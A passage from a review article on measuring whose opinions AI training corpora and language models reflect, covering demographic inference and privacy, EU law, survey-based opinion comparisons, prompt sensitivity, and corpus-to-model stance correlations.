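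Training models to refuse such requests doesn't resolve the conflict. When Pipal and colleagues told Haiku which county each voter lived in, it labelled the race of 31.1% of voters, compared with 53.8% without the county, even though the county made race easier to infer. They suggest that the added detail made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person. Refusals may protect people, but they also skew any total based on the remaining answers.

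### Alternatives to inference

The simplest alternative is to use only what authors say about themselves, as Lucy and colleagues did. This respects people's own choice of words, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't write a self-description and most traits that people seldom mention. It also carries some privacy risk, because gathering scattered statements into a database makes them easier to search. Lucy and colleagues advise others who use their data to report only aggregate results and to paraphrase any examples.

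An auditor who does infer authors' identities can choose to publish only totals, with a stated margin of error. Readers then can't tell from the audit who wrote any particular page, but that is a small loss. The margin of error is a bigger problem, because it may be too wide for estimates about small groups to be useful, and calculating it requires a sample of people whose identities the auditor knows.

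Auditors can measure dialect or stance without making any claim about the author, but neither measure shows how much a group wrote. Tatman's objection also still partly applies to both. The dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used was trained using the racial makeup of neighbourhoods, and somebody could easily use its labels to guess a writer's race. Running a stance classifier on signed articles produces a list of named people's political opinions.

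Asking people is the best answer to the problem of consent. One healthcare practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that their organisation thinks of data collection as "data donation", like giving blood. Volunteers could give an auditor the addresses of pages they had written and whatever they wanted to say about themselves, and the auditor could check how many of those pages a corpus's filters had kept. The auditor would then be testing the filters without guessing anyone's identity. This method couldn't establish a group's share of the whole corpus, because volunteers are unlikely to be typical of web authors.

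Such samples also tend to include too few people from the groups auditors most need to study. Pagan and colleagues studied 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey, but only 17 were Asian, and the group was older than Twitter's users as a whole. The team can't share the posts publicly, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

Companies that can reach their users can also use differentially private federated statistics, which Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* discusses. Apple has used the method to check a new feature for bias. People's data stay on their own devices, and the system adds random noise so that the combined statistics reveal very little about any one person. The noise makes the statistics less accurate, especially for small groups. The method is also of little use for an existing web crawl, because auditors can't query the devices of the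 people who wrote the text.

### What European law permits and discloses

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not on the list, but the regulation's ordinary rules still cover them. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have "manifestly made public", and some research and statistics for which EU or national law provides safeguards.

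An inferred trait can count as sensitive too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of somebody's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 of the GDPR covers such information. An auditor who runs a race classifier on the names of European authors is therefore probably processing sensitive data, even if the published audit gives only a total. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics, but it may cover the steps that produce them. An author makes their religion public by writing about being Catholic, not merely by having a surname that sounds Catholic.

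Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The provider may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. This permission was not written for independent researchers auditing a web corpus. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and models, so anyone relying on it should check whether the text has changed.

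Another part of the Act gives outsiders some information they don't have to infer. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and synthetic text. For pages they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for smaller companies. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

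Dodge and colleagues' 2021 list of C4's largest websites illustrates what a list of domains can reveal, though it is not one of these summaries. Besides Google's patent archive, the top 25 include the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, several scientific publishers and the investment site Fool.com. An auditor can use such a list to check whether a particular newspaper or state broadcaster supplied text, and to look for countries whose domains are missing. If a summary names a public dataset, the auditor may be able to download it and run any of the tests described so far.

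The list of domains can't show who wrote the pages, what positions their writers took, or what the filters removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the blocklist's effect only because they had versions of C4 with and without it. A list limited to the top 10% of domains also omits the smallest sites, including many personal ones, where writers not published by newspapers are most likely to appear.

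## Surveys comparing models' opinions with those of populations

The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training corpora private, but anyone can question the chatbots. Researchers now ask language models the same questions about abortion, immigration and religion that pollsters have asked people for decades, then check which group's answers are closest to the model's. If one group wrote much of a corpus, one might expect a model trained on it to answer a little like that group.

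### Turning a poll into a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of this research. The team built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew had also asked respondents about themselves, so the team could work out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Catholics or people over 65, had answered. They then tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on the same questions.

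A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the team showed each model a question with lettered options and recorded how likely it was to continue with "A", "B", "C" and so on. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one. This gave them a distribution of answers to compare with the distribution among people, who each picked one answer.

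The order of the options matters in this comparison. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, counting each bit of probability by the number of steps it has to move. With *N* options, the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so

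*alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)*

averaged over all the questions. An alignment of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that all the people chose one end of the scale and the model chose the other.

Suppose that 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model gives the same options probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The easiest way to find the distance is to compare running totals. For the people these are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and for the model 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to a distance of 1.0. The alignment is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67.

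An imaginary model with the reverse of people's opinions scores 0.67, which seems high. Comparing the same people with other imaginary models shows how easily these scores can mislead.

| Model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The people's distribution reversed | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the people's most popular option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| All four options equally likely | 0.5 | 0.83 |

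A model that always gives the most popular answer scores no higher than the one with reversed opinions, and a model that answers at random scores higher than both. The formula measures how closely a model reproduces the full spread of opinion, so a model that puts all its probability on one option scores badly wherever people disagree.

### Which Americans the models resembled

All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the American population as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

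The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic faith. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-off and highly educated people. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with one of its post-trained models.

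| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, is further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals, though their score fell least. This is because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real liberals disagree with one another. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with the most common views of liberals and moderates instead of the full spread of their opinions, it matched them well.

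The base models' scores barely differ between groups, and random answering could explain the differences that remain. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a US census survey to models and found that many favoured the option labelled "A", whatever its content. After correction for this bias, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options. A model that answers at random will seem to resemble whichever group is most divided, because that group's answers are also the most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they reordered the options and changed the prompt, but this doesn't rule out random answering, which would produce the same ranking of groups every time.

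A later experiment suggests that base models do somewhat better than chance at reproducing Americans' opinions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Each model answered as the participant in an interview rather than choosing from lettered options, and a second model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Converted to the OpinionQA scale, the base version of Olmo 3 32B scored about 0.85, the post-trained version 0.79 and uniform random answers 0.81. The base models also reproduced which groups differed most from each other. They shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models doubled them. The base models' lead over random answers was small, however, and by a measure that ignores the order of the options, they beat random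 answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

### Steering a model towards a group

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models match a group's opinions better when told to represent that group, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They stated the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, put it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member, and then counted whichever method worked best on each question. Even with this generous scoring, the improvements were modest. Most models moved closer to all the groups by similar amounts, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

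Current models are still poor at simulating members of a demographic group. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol, answered survey questions on eight issues as 640 invented people. The models got the direction of the difference right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons between demographic groups.

Models do much better when researchers ask them to predict a group's answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 for percentages, and they predicted the direction of 79% to 83% of 382 group differences in European surveys, with predictions of no difference counted as half right. These two studies used different questions and methods, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar contrast within one experiment. Their post-trained models were generally worse than the base models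 at playing respondents but better at predicting the poll's results.

A model may have learned a good deal about what older or religious people think and still not answer as they would. Its default answers are therefore weak evidence that their views were missing from the training text.

### From groups to countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in dozens of countries. They put these questions to one of Anthropic's chatbots and scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options.

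By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also favored one answer far more strongly than any population did. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians preferred the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

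When the team asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes caricatured them. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, nearly the same share as among Americans. When answering for a Russian, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and generated the explanation that Russians tend to hold conservative views on sexuality.

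Other early studies used the World Values Survey or similar questionnaires and reached compatible results. According to the review in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Arora and others (2023) found that models' answers correlated only weakly with people's. Tao and others (2024) found that naming a country in the prompt improved the match for some countries and worsened it for others. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale, so they hardly distinguished one culture from another.

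Newer models respond more usefully to a country's name, but the effect depends on how the prompt uses the name. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in the languages of 13 national samples. With a plain question in English, the gaps between the models' answers and those of the local population were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed these gaps.

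| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even then most of the gap remained. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer while the people it was meant to match disagreed. The improvements came mainly on topics such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult.

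### European respondents and current models

Country averages hide differences between people in the same country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers avoided the World Values Survey partly because current models have probably memorised its questions and published results. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers kept its most common answer. To score how well a person matched a model, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1.

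People with more education, higher incomes and more interest in politics held opinions closer to the models' on average, while religious people's were further away. Muslims were the furthest of all the social groups. Among countries, Sweden was the closest and Bulgaria the furthest. They differed by 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point scale. The differences are consistent across many questions but too small to indicate opposite worldviews.

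The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social makeup. Bulgaria's low score therefore probably doesn't just reflect its mix of graduates, rich people and religious believers. Country alone explained at least as much of the variation in individuals' scores as 15 social characteristics combined. But for most models, country explained much less when the team looked only at 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how important tradition or adventure is to someone. A ranking of countries therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose. The team suspects that questions on gender equality and homosexuality account for some of the religious gap, since most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

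Overall scores are less informative than the differences between groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, at 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which probably raised its score because the middle is never very far from anyone's answer.

### Values in everyday answers

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 of the prompts and chose their favourite of four replies to each one. One of the four replies was balanced, and two others expressed opposite values. For instance, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might be religious and another secular.

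The analysis used two dimensions that researchers had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both. The team then had 21 models write their own replies to the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge the values in those replies. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people fell within the range of values that the models covered.

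The 41% figure is approximate. Each person's score on a dimension comes from about seven prompts on average, while a model's comes from roughly three times as many. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, so they look more varied than they are. GPT-4o also misjudged 9% to 20% of the test replies, depending on the language and dimension. Neither problem would explain why 21 models all lean in the same direction.

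The models could write the missing kinds of reply. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked for four replies representing diverse values, without naming any, this rose to 60%. They conclude that the models can express a wide range of values but default to some of them. They collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies deliberately varied in this way, so that developers can train models on people's actual disagreements.

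In a smaller audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for personal advice on ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and disagreeing with a manager. The prompts covered users from ten countries and seven languages. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist. The advice was most individualist about marriage and women's careers, and slightly too deferential about challenging a manager.

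The size of these gaps is doubtful, because the audit matched each dilemma to a single survey question and rescaled the answers to the same five-point scale. For arranged marriage, the benchmark was people's attitude to divorce, yet somebody can accept divorce and still want their parents to choose their spouse. Identical advice for everyone would also produce part of the pattern. Nigeria is at the collectivist end of the audit's survey scale and Japan at the individualist end, so the gap would be large for Nigeria and small or negative for Japan. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to old stereotypes in the training data, but the audit didn't examine training data.

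### Whether a language brings its speakers' values

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) set out to test, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, whether models pick up values along with text or mainly from post-training. In the first case, a model answering in Danish should lean towards Danish opinions, because Danes wrote most of the Danish it learned from. In the second, it should lean towards American opinions, because post-training is mostly in English.

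In one study, researchers asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write down their responses. Another model labelled each invented response as for or against. The researchers then ranked the topics by the share of responses in favour and correlated this ranking with one from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three successive OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o.

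Models with better language skills, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not reliably match the speakers' values more closely. Among the Gemma models, the more skilled ones matched better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled ones matched worse. Each family had only three models, so adding one could easily change either trend. The best correlations were only about 0.4. A model's consistency from one answer to the next predicted its match better than its language skills did, which makes sense because erratic answers can't closely match those of any population.

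The test of American influence was also inconclusive. In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the Dutch. In Danish, three of the six were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese none were closer to Americans. Neither explanation predicts all three results. The countries' answers are also strongly correlated with each other, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so it is hard to tell which country's opinions a noisy set of answers most resembles.

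Later results are just as mixed. Jeripity Venkata's audit found that switching from English to the user's language, while keeping the stated country the same, made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers leaned less secular in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models shifted towards traditional values in Hindi. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. The evidence so far does not show that adding text in a language to a training corpus will give a model the opinions of that language's speakers.

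### When the question changes the answer

All these comparisons assume that a model has opinions stable enough to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this assumption with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that many researchers had given to models. Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option.

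Most earlier studies told the models to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to choose an option, and five chose one at most once. The models usually replied that an AI has no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Forcing an answer therefore produces a position the model wouldn't otherwise have taken.

The team next tried ten near-identical wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model to 14. Each model's overall position on the test moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the team asked for a short opinion piece or blog post instead of a multiple-choice answer, the models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements, and never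 switched the other way. This suggests that some of the multiple-choice agreement came from a tendency to agree regardless of the statement.

Khan and colleagues compared the effects of question format with differences between countries. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes alone often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical variation between countries, which was a standard deviation of 0.114 across 15 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

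Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known claim by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The published ranking therefore describes what the model does when it has to choose, which most users never make it do. The model may still have a leaning, because a forced choice can reveal one that a neutral answer hides.

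The preferences a model expresses also depend on the task it is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries (for example, which has "better vibes") or pairs of outcomes. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Their preferences among countries differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five, so the problem doesn't seem to be going away as models become more capable. Broad priorities among different kinds of outcome mostly held across tasks, but finer trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

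### Averaging, direction and open answers

Unstable answers can still have a meaningful average if changes in wording only add random noise. Researchers can then use many wordings, reverse the options, repeat each question and report the range of results. But some changes push every model the same way. When Trhlik and colleagues gave no writing task, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across tasks. Most surveys use this kind of bare question, and repeating it would only make the estimate for that unusual situation more precise.

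A stronger reply is that a model's general direction often stays the same even when its exact position changes. Both models in the wording test by Röttger and colleagues stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing a 2024 study in which David Rozado found that models leaned the same way on many different political questionnaires. Wightman and colleagues' results also support this view, because the differences between social groups looked similar for models from four companies even though the models' overall scores varied widely. Claims about broad direction are therefore much safer than claims about distances or rankings of neighbouring countries.

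Many researchers now prefer open-ended answers, which are closer to real use and avoid models' tendency to pick option "A". But these answers can also be inconsistent. In the open-ended test by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 still gave contradictory answers on 13 statements and the Mistral model on 10. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values inferred from five small models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with those inferred from their longer arguments about the same dilemmas. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Even the values in long answers changed with the number of arguments the researchers asked for, especially on OpinionQA topics. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting people are worried about and limiting conclusions to that setting. This is sensible, though it means giving up on a single answer to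 the question of whose opinions a model reflects.

### From resemblance to cause

Even a careful survey that established whose opinions a model resembles would not show that those people's writing caused the model's answers. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models in their study resembled the same groups because the models had all learned from the internet, and so from similar writers. This is plausible, but they did not compare the models with any corpus, and near-random answers could produce much of this pattern.

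The opinions of post-trained models have more possible sources. The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned from mostly English text, from ratings by North Americans and from a written list of principles. Any of these could have drawn it towards American opinions. The team found that the amount of training on human ratings made little difference, which is some evidence against the ratings as the cause but doesn't show whether the text or the principles were responsible.

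Models clearly resemble some populations for reasons other than how much of the training text those populations wrote. The ten models that Wightman and colleagues tested were closer in opinion to Swedes than to any other nation in the survey, yet a country of about ten million people can't have written much of their training text. Swedes presumably share many opinions with whoever did influence the models. The same survey found that people who spend the most time online were closer to the models than average, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that these people may have written more of the training text. But people who spend little or no time online were also closer than average, and they must have written very little of it.

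## Correlations between the opinions in a corpus and the opinions of its model

Some developers publish the corpora they train on, so researchers can compare a model's opinions with those in its training text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released its OLMo models with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, and other researchers have built search tools for it. Anyone can look up which positions Dolma's documents take on abortion, ask OLMo about abortion, and repeat this for other issues to see whether the model's answers vary with the documents' positions. This is much cheaper than training new models on altered corpora, but it gives weaker evidence.

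### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made this comparison for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case, and each answer either agreed or disagreed with the Court's decision. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight post-trained models. Each model answered 30 times per case, across six versions of the question, and they recorded how often its answers agreed with the Court.

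They then estimated the position of five open corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. For each case, they searched for keywords on the subject and the names of the parties. For a case about executions, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept documents of up to about 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 per case in Dolma. Meta's Llama 3 70B set aside unrelated documents and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each of the others supported the Court's decision. The team converted the average rating for each case into a probability of supporting the decision.

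Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of people who read a sample of the documents. The sample was 80 documents according to the main text and 60 according to the appendix. Two human readers who both rated 20 of the documents had a correlation of 0.76 with each other, which is only slightly higher. Some of the averages still look odd. In two cases about access to Donald Trump's financial records, Dolma's documents averaged about 1.5, which means strong opposition to rulings that 61% of the public and about 85% of Democrats supported. It's hard to believe that web pages on the subject were so one-sided. Llama may have treated reports of Trump's objections as agreement with them.

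The two OLMo models were trained on Dolma, and their opinions had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in the corpus across the 32 cases. Neither model correlated significantly with the survey respondents. The team used the Williams test to compare each model's correlation with a corpus to its correlation with people, because the test accounts for both correlations depending on the same model answers. Both OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the groups of respondents. Llama 3 70B's correlations with RedPajama (0.53) and Democrats (0.48), however, did not differ significantly.

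Only the OLMo models had trained on the exact corpus that the team examined. For the others, the team used the closest public equivalent, except for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose corpora are unknown. The opinions of GPT-4o, Gemma and both Llama models also correlated significantly with those in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, so a model doesn't need to have trained on a corpus to match its opinions. The opinions of two older models, T0 and BLOOMZ, did not correlate significantly even with those in the corpora closest to their own.

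### The political leaning of open corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) takes random samples of whole datasets, because a keyword search finds only documents about the chosen cases. The paper's 2026 revision covers six datasets: two for pretraining and two for post-training Olmo 3, RefinedWeb (used for Falcon2), and the Pile (used for Pythia). The team drew about 200,000 documents from most of the datasets by reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection in a single pass through the data. To check that this was enough, they compared samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from Dolma. The shares of left-leaning and right-leaning documents differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

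Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral in the American sense, based on its vocabulary, policy positions and topics. Documents with no political content counted as neutral. In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 6.28, though both were rare. In the first version of the paper, which used a different classifier, 3.0% to 5.2% of the documents in pretraining datasets leaned left and 1.3% to 1.6% leaned right.

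Left-leaning and right-leaning documents came from different kinds of sites. In Dolma, the largest sources of left-leaning text were the *Guardian* and HuffPost, while right-leaning text came more from blogs and from online communities such as FreeRepublic. The contrast was sharper in Dolmino, a more strictly filtered dataset for the last part of pretraining. Leading news outlets supplied 14% of its left-leaning documents but only 1% of its right-leaning ones, and prominent right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model trained on this text would learn conservative opinion mainly in its less mainstream forms, which a count of documents wouldn't reveal.

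The political mix of training corpora may also be changing. *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, reports that center-left American news sites block AI crawlers far more often than right-wing ones do. The research measured only what crawlers can reach, not what corpora contain.

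### How classification errors affect the ratios

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. Qwen3.5 found 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma 4 found 50% and 68%. If the classifiers perform similarly on web text, they miss a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, and the true ratios of left to right are higher than reported. The team counted a document as political if either model did, which should reduce this problem.

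False alarms matter more, because the vast majority of documents are neutral. The classifier in the first version, Llama 3.1 70B, mislabelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. That left-to-right ratio of 2.6 to 1 is within the range of 2.3 to 3.1 that it found in the pretraining datasets, so false alarms alone could have produced about the same imbalance. They must be much rarer in web text than in news, since the classifier labelled only 4% to 7% of these datasets as political, but nobody has measured how much rarer. The newer classifiers' mistakes are more balanced. By the published figures, Qwen3.5 wrongly labelled about 93 test articles as left-leaning and 105 as right-leaning, and Gemma 4 about 90 and 63. Mistakes in those proportions would not produce even the lowest ratio in the revised paper.

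The team also tried to avoid classifiers by counting documents from 94 well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents in the three datasets that record web addresses. But this check adds little, because 74 of the 94 outlets are left-leaning, and their share would be 79% even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents.

The direction of the imbalance is fairly well supported, at least on social issues. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4 and also found strong left-leaning majorities on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion. It found economic topics relatively balanced, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by nearly three to one in RefinedWeb, which also comes from Common Crawl. The two papers used different topics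 and methods, and a general statement that the web leans left leaves out their disagreement on economic topics.

### Stances on eight policy issues

To compare the corpora with their models, Ceron and colleagues used eight broad policy issues. A language model judged whether each politically leaning document supported or opposed each policy, and the team calculated

*stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)*

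A stance of 1 means every document with a position supports the policy, −1 means every one opposes it, and 0 is an even split. Neutral documents don't count. In the sample from Dolma, 4,219 documents supported liberal social policies, such as protections for minorities, and 1,137 opposed them, so the stance is (4,219 − 1,137) ÷ 5,356, or 0.58. The table shows the stances calculated from the published counts for Dolma, the Pile and the preference-optimisation data of OLMo 2, an earlier model.

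| Policy | Dolma | The Pile | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Liberal social policy | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| A larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Restricting migration | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economics | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
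| Restricting public spending | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.78 |

The stance classifier also makes mistakes. Its precision averaged 0.77 on 200 human-labelled documents per issue, so roughly a quarter of the stances it assigned were wrong. Precision was lowest on law and order, at 0.69. Some issues had few clear examples to test it on, and one had only 21 supporting and 8 opposing documents.

The team measured the models' stances by asking them about statements from voting-advice questionnaires, which help voters find the party closest to their views. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the datasets at 0.88 on average. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was only 0.66, which was not statistically significant. This exception is important because Pythia is a base model, so no post-training could have changed its opinions, and the Pile is the corpus it trained on.

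The pretraining datasets resembled each other even more closely than they resembled the models. Correlations between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.93 to 0.997 and averaged 0.96, although different organisations had built them with different filters.

### How much eight issues can show

A correlation across only eight issues can vary a lot by chance. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.88, and of slightly below zero to 0.93 for Pythia's 0.66. The data therefore can't show whether Pythia really matches its corpus less well than the other models do. The intervals account only for the small number of issues, not for errors in classifying documents or for models that answer inconsistently.

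The eight issues may provide fewer than eight independent tests. The American left generally supports the first four policies in the table and opposes the last four, and every dataset in the table has positive scores for the first four and negative scores for the last four. A hypothetical model that always took the left-wing side, scoring 1 on the first four policies and −1 on the rest, would have a correlation of 0.93 with Dolma and 0.90 with the Pile. This is higher than the average for the real models, although the hypothetical model has learned nothing about which left-wing positions are more common in the text. Much of a high correlation can therefore come from the corpus and the model both leaning left.

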